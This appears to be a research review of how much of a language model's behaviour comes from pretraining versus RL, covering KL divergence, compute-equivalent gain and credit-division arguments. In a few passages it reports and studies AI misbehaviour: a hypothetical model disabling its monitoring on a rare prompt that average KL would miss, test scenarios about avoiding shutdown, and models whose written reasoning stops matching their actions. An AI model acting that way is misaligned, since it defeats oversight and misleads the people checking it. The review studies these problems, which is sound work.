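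They published separate figures for the two smallest models. In the table, self-SFT means training on the initial model's own correct answers, SFT uses answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, and each cell gives the KL followed by the loss in percentage points:

| Model and task | Self-SFT | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
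| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

RL has the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every row. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence caused less forgetting in four of the six rows. Divergence predicts forgetting even less well across tasks. The Llama model had a divergence of 70.6 after RL on Countdown and lost no points, while the Qwen model had a divergence of 3.0 after self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points. Values in the hundreds suggest that these are totals for whole outputs, so differences in output length may explain some of these mismatches. Chen and colleagues also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples.

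Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one, and found a similar balance of learning and forgetting in every case except the Llama models on IFEval. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they attribute RL's advantage to training on the model's own current outputs. SFT gained much of the same advantage when they generated fresh training text at the start of each pass through the data.

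A toy simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests how RL could leave old behavior alone. It represented old knowledge and a new task as two separate peaks in a probability distribution. A policy with only one peak had to abandon the old task to reach the new one, and training with the RL-like objective lost slightly more of the old task than training with the SFT-like one. When the policy started with two peaks, the RL-like objective moved one and left the other nearly untouched. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result, in which the pressure on the old peak becomes exponentially small as the peaks get further apart. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, though, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was too far from anything the policy already did.

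### Later tests

Several papers from 2026 bear on whether KL predicts forgetting, and their results conflict.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports the link. It trained models for safety with GRPO and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the divergence per token grew, though larger models lost less. These scores come closer to measuring disposition than those in most forgetting experiments, but the relationship was reported within only one kind of fine-tuning. The theory in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the link rather than testing it.

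The clearest failure to replicate comes from Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They taught two models new facts from documents and compared the divergence on those documents with the loss on instruction following and mathematics. The eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, and three were negative. Each correlation was calculated from only a handful of models, and none of the training was RL, so this is stronger evidence against a general law than against using KL for RL.

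Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found a counterexample to the link between KL divergence and forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, and then continued with RL. The RL model diverged more from the original than the SFT model did, but retained more of its earlier abilities. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads that the original model relied on for the task, compared with 52% after SFT. The researchers tested only one small model and measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one.

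That choice of prompts may explain some of the conflict. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if a model has fully learned an old task, the later rise in its loss on that task equals KL(π₀‖π) averaged over the task's inputs. So on old prompts, KL is tied to lost predictive accuracy almost by definition. We still need to explain why KL on new prompts should predict anything about old ones.

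Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that it does so only when the two sets of prompts are similar. They trained models that handle both images and text on a series of recent reasoning tasks, from medical questions to navigation. Ordinary RL forgot a good deal, and GRPO's penalty, which measures KL on the current task, made learning slower without preventing this. They also prove a limit based on the old task:

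loss of average reward ≤ B × √(H × K / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and K the average KL(π₀‖π) per token on the old task. The limit is weak in practice. With pass-or-fail rewards and K = 0.019 nats, the value measured on IFEval after RL, the limit exceeds 1 when H is above about 105 tokens. A limit above 1 is uninformative because a pass rate can't fall by more than 1.

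### Style, character and rare prompts

KL could predict forgetting perfectly and still be a poor measure of disposition, partly because it does not discount changes in style. If the base policy opens 1% of its answers with "Okay" and the RL model opens all of them that way, that token alone contributes ln 100, or 4.6 nats, even if the rest of the answer is the same. If the base policy tells the truth on a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the RL model only 10% of the time, that change contributes 1.76 nats, less than half as much.

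Much of the measured divergence seems to come from changes other than selecting correct answers, such as wording, layout or chance drift. RL raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Huan and colleagues' model from 60% to 88%. Even if the base policy solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, a policy can solve it every time with a divergence of just 6.9 nats. But at 0.084 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a divergence of 42 nats, so selecting correct answers can't account for most of it. When asked to write a resignation email, their SFT model ranked 158 tokens differently from the base model, including many instances of "Wait" and "Hmm", while their RL model ranked 14 differently.

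Forgetting is also different from a change in character. Most of the benchmarks in these experiments test abilities, and a model could keep every ability while becoming more willing to deceive, or forget some chemistry and stay just as honest. KL can't separate these cases because it has no sign. If a model tells the truth half the time, a move to 90% gives the same divergence as a move to 10%.

The most serious problem for safety is the average over prompts. Suppose RL leaves a model unchanged except on one prompt in a million, where an output that had a probability of 2 in a billion becomes nearly certain. The divergence on that prompt is about 20 nats, and its contribution to the average is

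20 × 0.000001 = 0.00002 nats

If RL changed a model's behavior on only one prompt in a million, the average KL divergence could be as small as 0.00002. The smallest divergence that Chen and colleagues measured after RL was 0.4, which is 20,000 times as large. A sample of 100 random prompts would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including an affected prompt, and a tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance. If the model disables its monitoring on that prompt, the average is almost useless for judging the risk. A tester can raise the measured divergence by choosing prompts that offer a chance to lie or cheat, but the main difficulty is then knowing which situations to test.

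## Compute-equivalent gains

Unlike KL divergence and weight distance, which measure how much RL changes a model, compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures how much RL improves performance, expressed as a multiple of pretraining compute. If RL raises a benchmark score by ten points, and a developer would have needed eight times the pretraining compute to get the same score without RL, the CEG is 8, even if RL used only a hundredth as much compute as pretraining.

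### How the gain is calculated

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the measure to compare techniques that improve a model after pretraining, from prompts and tools to RL. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
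3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to score p*.
4. Divide to get CEG = C′/C.

The third step is the hard one because developers rarely train a much larger model just to make this comparison. Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for published cases in which a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on the CEG. They ran no experiments of their own. Most of the techniques had a CEG above 5 and some were above 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining.

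Davidson and colleagues' main RL example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with SFT and then with RL from human feedback. The RL took about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining. When people compared the models' answers, adding RL to SFT helped more than making the model 130 times larger. SFT alone had helped more than a 30-fold increase in model size, so they multiplied the two to get a combined CEG of more than 3,900. They consider this too optimistic, because the RL optimized for human preference, which is also what the comparison measured. The combined CEG was above 130 on three other benchmarks, including one for truthfulness, but there was no gain on many more.

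### Ten points on a flattening curve

The CEG depends on how steeply the score rises with pretraining compute. Suppose a benchmark score S, in percent, follows this curve:

S = 70 × C / (C + C₀)

C₀ is the compute that gives a score of 35%. More pretraining always helps, but the score never reaches 70%. Solving for compute gives C/C₀ = S/(70 − S), so the same ten-point gain from RL has very different values:

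| Score before and after RL | C/C₀ before | C/C₀ to match | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 55% to 65% | 3.67 | 13 | 3.5 |
| 59% to 69% | 5.36 | 69 | 12.9 |
| 62% to 72% | 7.75 | none | undefined |

Small errors in the score also change the CEG more near the ceiling. If the true score in the third row were 68.5%, the CEG would be 8.5; at 69.5%, it would be 26.

Real estimates have the same problem. When Davidson and colleagues had no suitable pair of models to compare, they sometimes assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In one case, 200 times the pretraining compute had raised a mathematics score by 20 points and a new technique raised it by 8, so they estimated the CEG as 200^(8/20), or about 8. For Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on scientific and mathematical text, the same approach gave 1,700 on a set of competition problems.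 The figure rose to 1,200,000 when the model also took a majority vote among many attempts. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates "implausibly high". A direct comparison with a larger model supports only the conclusion that the CEG of the fine-tuning is above 67.

A larger model can score lower than a smaller one. This happened on Aqua, one of eight datasets used to estimate the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from asking a model to reason step by step. The fitted line sloped downward, so although step-by-step reasoning improved the score, its CEG came out as 0.05, which the paper dismisses as meaningless. On the other seven datasets, the CEG was between 1.2 and 2. An earlier estimate had put the CEG above 9 on many benchmarks, partly because Google had trained the largest model in that comparison on too little text for its size.

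### Estimates for reasoning models

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the method to o1, OpenAI's first model trained with RL to reason at length. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then calculated how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Estimates for other benchmarks and pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

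These figures are rough. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o, and the curve doesn't account for improvements in pretraining methods, which could make the compute-equivalent gain of RL look too small. There is no comparable estimate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because Epoch AI had too few DeepSeek models to fit a curve.

The CEG also varied between benchmarks. For one Claude model it was four times as high on a mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks tend to use tasks with easily checked answers, which are also the easiest tasks to train on with RL, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the effect on other work.

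Even with a precise CEG, RL's share of the result depends on how one counts compute. Suppose pretraining took 10²⁵ FLOP and RL has a CEG of 10. RL is then equivalent to another 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, or 90% of the combined 10²⁶. But each extra FLOP of pretraining improves the model less than the one before, so one could count orders of magnitude instead. RL would then account for one of 26, or about 4%. If one counted from a small model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, RL would account for one of six, or 17%.

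### Separating RL from longer reasoning

A reasoning model scores higher partly because it writes much more before it answers. A comparison of training compute leaves out the compute this takes every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. It credited the improvement without extended thinking to training and the rest to longer reasoning, and the two contributed about equally to the compute-equivalent gain. But even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one.

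Toby Ord used the same data to correct for this. He plotted the newer model's score against the length of its answers and found a nearly straight line when length was on a logarithmic scale. He then read off what that model would score if it wrote as little as the older one. The difference between this and the older model's actual score is the effect of RL at equal length:

| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning |
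|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

Longer reasoning therefore accounts for 63% to 92% of the improvement. Like Epoch AI, Ord assumes that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added.

This split matters to a company that pays for every token, but it can mislead in the ratio argument. RL taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, and crediting that large change in behavior to inference compute would leave out much of what RL did.

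### Ord's exchange rates and the replies

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) estimates how much more RL compute it takes to keep improving a model. The estimate relies mainly on two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for RL is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart covering o1 and o3 shows a similar rise, from 26% to 88%, over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

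To bring in pretraining, Ord used earlier estimates that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more compute at use:

100× pretraining ≈ 1,000× compute at use ≈ 1,000,000× RL

Up to GPT-4, each GPT generation used roughly 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. If RL compute must grow a millionfold to give the same improvement, then ten times more RL compute has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 10^(2/6), or only about 2.2.

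Ord argues that scaling up RL was still an efficient use of compute while RL's share of the total was tiny. If o1's total training compute was 1.01 times its pretraining compute, ten times more RL would raise the total to only 1.1 times pretraining compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total from 2 times pretraining compute to 11 times, a 5.5-fold increase. A chart from the AI company xAI suggests its Grok 4 model had reached this point by July 2025.

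Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the RL data are too thin for strong conclusions. The charts have few points, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis. The missing numbers are less of a problem than they seem, because *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a later version of Ord's essay, includes a labeled copy that confirms the hundredfold range.

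Epoch AI's more important objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. In one published comparison, a newer RL method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on RL when it was a small part of the cost, so Epoch AI thinks RL has probably become more efficient since. Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has driven much of the recent gain is consistent with this.

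The compute used to run a model is also an unstable reference, because the amount needed to reach a given score can change within months. In April 2025, an OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, a different OpenAI model reached about the same score with 5 million tokens.

Ord's essay connected RL's slow scaling to the small amount of information in each reward, but a reader questioned this explanation. If RL were 10,000 times less efficient throughout, its curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic scale without becoming flatter. Rollouts that lengthen during training could flatten it. If their length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps, which alone would halve the slope.

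Ord agreed that low information content doesn't explain the full shape of the pattern. The reader guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining for the same gain, while Ord had estimated three times as many. Under the reader's guess, a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would match a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, rather than the 1,000,000-fold increase implied by Ord's estimate. Because these estimates vary so widely, the exchange rate is a weak basis for predicting what more RL will do.

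### Where the factor helps and where it fails

Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) has an advantage over counting FLOP because it depends on the performance a run reaches. Two RL runs that reach the same score have the same CEG, even if one wastes most of its rollouts. CEG also reflects improvements in algorithms, and it measures pretraining and RL in the same unit.

The result still depends on how one scores success. For the larger chess models that Shen and colleagues trained, RL could have a CEG well above 1 for single attempts but only about 1 for the best of 16 attempts.

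The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) also depends on the size of the pretraining run. Shen and colleagues repeated part of their study with a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained mostly on mathematical text. As in their chess experiments, versions pretrained on more text, up to 200 billion tokens, improved faster under RL. A CEG measured on one model may therefore not apply to a larger one.

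For some abilities, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) may not be finite. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists RL from human feedback and from verifiable rewards among changes that can't really be quantified as efficiency. A reader objected that a small model with RL can match a larger one without it, which is enough to calculate a CEG, but added that RL had made possible tasks that were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. If no amount of pretraining would have been enough for those tasks, their CEG is undefined. Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for many AI agents for this reason. Even a finite CEG may describe a model that nobody could train, since there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

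### A version for dispositions

Davidson and colleagues excluded benchmarks of fairness, alignment and safety from their calculations. These would be difficult to include anyway. More pretraining usually makes a model better at solving problems, but it doesn't make the model steadily more honest, so one can't convert a change in honesty into an equivalent amount of compute.

A compute-equivalent measure for dispositions would have to vary the content of the pretraining text as well as its amount. For example, an experiment could measure how many tokens about honest or dishonest conduct would shift a model's behavior as much as a given RL run does.

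The nearest formal precedent is *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), which compared models trained only on Python code with models trained first on ordinary text and then on Python. The "effective data transferred" is the extra Python that a model of the same size, trained only on Python, would have needed to match the pretrained model's loss. For a 40-million-parameter model trained on 300,000 characters of Python after pretraining, the effective data transferred was about 1,000 times that amount.

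When Python was scarce, the results followed a simple law:

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python data used in fine-tuning, both in characters, and N is the number of parameters. Ten times more fine-tuning data raises D_T by a factor of only 1.5, so the benefit of pretraining shrinks relative to the fine-tuning data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a related law to compare the value of adding fine-tuning data with that of adding pretraining data.

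For dispositions, a behavioral score would replace the loss. One would measure the shift caused by RL, find how much pretraining text produces the same shift, and divide that amount by the number of RL tokens. Hernandez and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to RL, and warn that their estimates become unreliable where the loss curves flatten. In some small models with plenty of Python data, pretraining on text made the final result worse, so a disposition measure would have to allow for negative values.

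### Experiments that change dispositions with text

No one seems to have made the full calculation, but several 2026 studies have measured parts of it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. In test scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown, the added documents cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions from sources the documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

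Tice and colleagues then gave both models the same SFT, on about 4 billion tokens, and the same preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with the added text. The added text had a larger effect than this post-training, but the comparison doesn't give a fair exchange rate between the two, because the added documents addressed deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training mostly addressed misuse and toxic content. Adding documents only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

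The unit used to measure text can also change the result of a comparison. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to show compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test after training on 3,000 documents, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers. But the documents contained 5.12 million tokens and the questions and answers only 0.19 million, so the documents' advantage might not hold with equal numbers of tokens. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples, so the number of tokens needed to produce a behavior also depends on when one measures it.

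Baines, Bostock and colleagues come closest to an exchange rate in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored profit over the charter, this fell to 13%.

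Those examples contained 45,000 tokens by one count in the paper and 80,000 by another, so each token outweighed roughly 2,400 to 4,200 tokens of the earlier text. This ratio isn't stable either, since larger amounts of charter text didn't remove the effect of the conflicting examples. It also depends on the test. In ordinary conversation, the two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often, so a questionnaire would not have detected the change.

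Baines and colleagues also replaced SFT with RL on the ambiguous decisions, using a different model. Training on the charter had raised rule-following by 34% after SFT, but raised it by only 8% after RL without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the more profitable ship anyway.

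## The view that no single ratio is meaningful

In the trading-ship experiment, training on the charter had less effect when followed by RL than when followed by SFT, although the RL runs used a different model. If the effect of one stage depends on another in this way, there may be no general answer to what share of a model comes from each, and a better unit wouldn't help. One reader of Byrnes's post took roughly this position, arguing that people care about qualitative properties of a model that no such number captures. Another thought the interaction between imitation and RL probably mattered more than the division of credit.

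### Lewontin's argument

The general argument comes from genetics. The biologist Richard Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article, criticized attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, one can measure their contributions by counting bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd, even though both are in the same unit. Comparing pretraining and RL in FLOP might have the same problem.

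Geneticists usually avoid the problem by studying differences among individuals. Analysis of variance splits those differences into parts due to genes, environment and their interaction. Lewontin objected that this is only a "local analysis", because the answer depends on which genes and environments the population contains.

The same thing can happen with models. Suppose a model's score is a × b, where a stands for the quality of its pretraining and b for the quality of its RL. Two researchers each study four models, one for every combination of two values of a and two of b:

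| Values in the sample | Scores | Variance from pretraining | Variance from RL | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 or 9, b = 4 or 6 | 4, 6, 36, 54 | 90.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| a = 4 or 6, b = 1 or 9 | 4, 36, 6, 54 | 5.7% | 90.7% | 3.6% |

The first researcher would conclude that pretraining explains nearly everything, and the second would conclude that RL does, even though the same formula produced both sets of scores. A survey of today's models could mislead in the same way if the companies that built them used similar pretraining but very different RL.

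Lewontin also warned against using such percentages to predict the effect of an intervention. Genes may account for all the variation in a trait within one population, yet a simple change in the environment could alter the trait completely. Likewise, even if pretraining explained every difference in honesty among current models, a new kind of RL might make all of them less honest.

The percentages would describe something general only if the effects were additive, meaning that a given RL run added the same number of points to every base model. The choice of sample then wouldn't matter.

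Taylor's *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited* (2006) criticizes Lewontin's examples for blurring the line between statistical effects and measurable factors. Likewise, if RL works better on one company's base model than on another's, we don't know whether the length of pretraining, the mix of text or something else caused the difference.

### Credit depends on the order

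The formula a × b also shows why adding the stages one at a time doesn't settle who gets the credit. Let a and b both start at 1. Pretraining raises a to 5 and RL raises b to 3, so the score goes from 1 to 15 and there are 14 points to divide:

| Order | Scores along the way | Credit to pretraining | Credit to RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining first | 1, 5, 15 | 4 | 10 |
| RL first | 1, 3, 15 | 12 | 2 |

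Pretraining alone adds 4 points and RL alone adds 2. The other 8, which equal (5 − 1) × (3 − 1), appear only when the model has had both, and they count toward whichever stage comes second.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which removes the problem in this example. Pretraining then gets 59% of the credit and RL 41% in either order. Byrnes's bits of selection also use a logarithm, but they would be independent of order only if RL multiplied the probability of success by the same factor in every model. An untrained model would almost never succeed, so RL would have almost nothing to reinforce and would add practically nothing.

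### Averaging over the orders

The standard way to divide credit among interacting contributors is the Shapley value, which averages the gain from adding each contributor over all the orders in which they could be added. In the example, pretraining gets (4 + 12)/2 = 8 points and RL gets (10 + 2)/2 = 6. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only division that satisfies a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total.

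This gives a unique number, but it's hard to say what it means. Removing pretraining would lower the score by 12 points and removing RL would lower it by 10, so the Shapley values of 8 and 6 predict neither loss. *Feature Importance* (2023), a critique of Shapley values in statistics, asks why importance should add up when factors interact, and what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean.

The result also depends on what counts as the absence of a stage. If a and b start at 0 instead of 1, whichever stage comes first adds nothing and the other adds everything. Each then gets exactly half the credit, even if a is 100 and b is 2. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a similar case with d inputs, each of which gets 1/d of the output whatever its value. A developer could then double the amount of RL without changing RL's share.

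*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) allows one to instead count only the orders that fit the known sequence of causes. Since pretraining comes first, it would get 4 points and RL 10. This is reasonable as a history of the score, but it credits RL with the whole interaction. In Byrnes's invented example, where RL raises the probability of success from 0.1% to 90%, RL would get 99.9% of the credit if measured in probability and 3% if measured in bits.

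### How pretraining changes the effect of RL

These difficulties would matter little if the effects of the two stages were nearly additive. Shen and colleagues tested this in chess by starting RL from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

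They also refitted their law four times, leaving out a different model size each time. In these fits, ten times more pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. If the effects of the two stages were additive, this figure would be zero.

Pretraining seems to affect both the success rate RL can reach and how fast RL improves it. Shen and colleagues ran RL on a model with 20 million parameters for long enough to estimate where its success rate would level off. Across ten runs from different checkpoints, the estimated limit ranged from 12% to 47% and was higher for checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss.

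Even so, the interaction is local in Lewontin's sense, since it varied with puzzle difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the larger and more heavily pretrained models had little left to gain, so extra RL compute helped them less. RL on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves to which the model already gave a high probability. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves more often.

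*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence of how pretraining affects the style of a model's answers. Zhao and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical text and sets of worked problems, each with a recognizable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in two different styles of code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. They then trained the models with RL on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. In most runs, the model soon wrote nearly all its solutions in one of these formats.

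It was hard to predict which format a model would favor after RL. One model with 150 million parameters began by writing 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but after RL it used TinyGSM almost exclusively. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new model started with a similar mix of formats, but RL shifted it toward OpenMathInstruct1 and its final accuracy was lower. When pretraining included all three datasets, RL led a 150-million-parameter model to favor TinyGSM and a 1-billion-parameter model to favor ordinary language. The reward did not depend on format, so neither pretraining nor RL explains the result by itself.

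Zhao and colleagues also tested their 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, which is harder than the problems used for RL:

| Worked problems in pretraining | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| TinyGSM, four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% | 10.2 | 1.3 |
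| All three | 33.4% | 43.8% | 10.4 | 1.3 |

RL raised the scores of the models with OpenMathInstruct2 by about twice as many points as it raised the others, but by the smallest multiple of their starting scores. The choice of scale therefore affects even which models appear to benefit more from RL.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early in pretraining RL can work. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to checkpoints from throughout that run. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone roughly matched SFT followed by RL.

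A blog post of the same name, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), explains that the early figure comes from the best of four random seeds tried on the early checkpoints. With an unlucky seed, the training reward rose almost identically but GSM8K accuracy barely improved. RL's contribution could thus be large or almost zero depending on the seed, even with the same pretraining and RL recipe.

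On harder competition problems, RL alone raised the model's score, but not to the level SFT reached. Bansal and colleagues then tried a model with four times as many parameters, which scored higher before and after RL but gained no more from it. When they added 10 billion tokens of math-heavy text to the smaller model's pretraining, RL improved it much more and matched SFT.

SFT also changed the effect of RL. Applied directly to a checkpoint, RL raised both the success rate on one attempt and the chance that at least one of 32 attempts would succeed. After SFT, RL still raised the single-attempt rate but slightly lowered the 32-attempt rate. This may partly explain why researchers disagree about whether RL teaches models anything new, since those who start from different points could both be right.

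A second chess study found an interaction between SFT and RL that is more relevant to a model's character. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) compared different kinds of SFT before RL in a 7-billion-parameter model. SFT on the best move alone led to the strongest play, but during RL the model's written reasoning stopped matching the moves it chose. SFT on sequences of several moves led to comparable play with reasoning that did match. The unfaithful reasoning therefore depended on the SFT as well as the RL, which wouldn't be clear from the first model alone.

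### Where one stage ends and the next begins

Any ratio also needs a boundary between pretraining and RL, but some common training methods have features of both. Mid-training, for example, uses the pretraining objective to prepare a model for RL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that mid-training plus RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar problems with the same training budget. One could credit this gain to pretraining, because mid-training uses its objective, or to RL, because mid-training prepares the model for it.

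*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes another mixed case. Its agents learn from the results of their own actions, as in RL, but get no reward, which makes the training more like imitation. After training with the same RL recipe, these agents outperformed agents that had first learned only from demonstrations. The gap grew during RL on one benchmark and narrowed on others, but never reversed.

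In one experiment, Bansal and colleagues computed an RL update and an SFT update from the same weights at every step and applied the average. One can still count the compute for each kind of update, but there is no checkpoint where SFT ends and RL begins. Among methods that used one worked solution per problem, this one produced the models most likely to solve a problem within 32 attempts, though they did worse on single attempts.

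Distillation makes it unclear whose RL to count. If one company trains a model with RLVR and a second company uses that model's reasoning, found on the internet, for SFT, Byrnes would count this as RL, even though the second company only trains its model to imitate text. He thinks the classification should depend on what one wants to find out, and he wants to know whether a model's reasoning will stay legible and its behavior humanlike. For that, the origin of the text matters more than the training objective, because rewards shaped the reasoning that the second model copies. On the same basis, he puts DPO closer to imitation, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues class it as RL.

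Byrnes's rule seems right for the ratio argument, but it gives a category without an amount. DeepSeek-V3 learned from the outputs of an R1 model, so by this rule the 0.2% of its GPU-hours used for post-training is too low, but it isn't clear how much to add. Counting all the RL behind the outputs would count the same RL again for every model that learns from them. Counting every distilled token as RL would overstate the influence of rewards, because the base policy would have written much of the text anyway.

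Pretraining text poses the same problem on a larger scale. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RL from human feedback, wrote the solutions in TinyGSM. When RL pushed Zhao and colleagues' models toward the TinyGSM format, it amplified a habit the models had learned in pretraining from an RL-trained model's output. The web pages in DeepSeek's pretraining data also contained such output. Applying Byrnes's rule strictly would mean finding out who or what wrote each document in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

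### Local questions

A developer can still ask what would happen if it doubled the RL and kept the base model fixed. In the product example, with a = 5 and b = 3, doubling b adds 15 points. With a = 1, it adds only 3. Both answers are exact, and neither requires dividing the credit for the original score.

Lewontin similarly wanted geneticists to replace percentages with the norm of reaction, a table that lists the trait produced by each combination of genes and environment. For language models, the table would list the behavior produced by each combination of base model and RL run. A developer can copy a base model exactly and train each copy differently, whereas researchers can't raise the same person in many environments. The philosopher Northcott, who extends Lewontin's criticism of analysis of variance, also thinks a better measure of causal strength is available.

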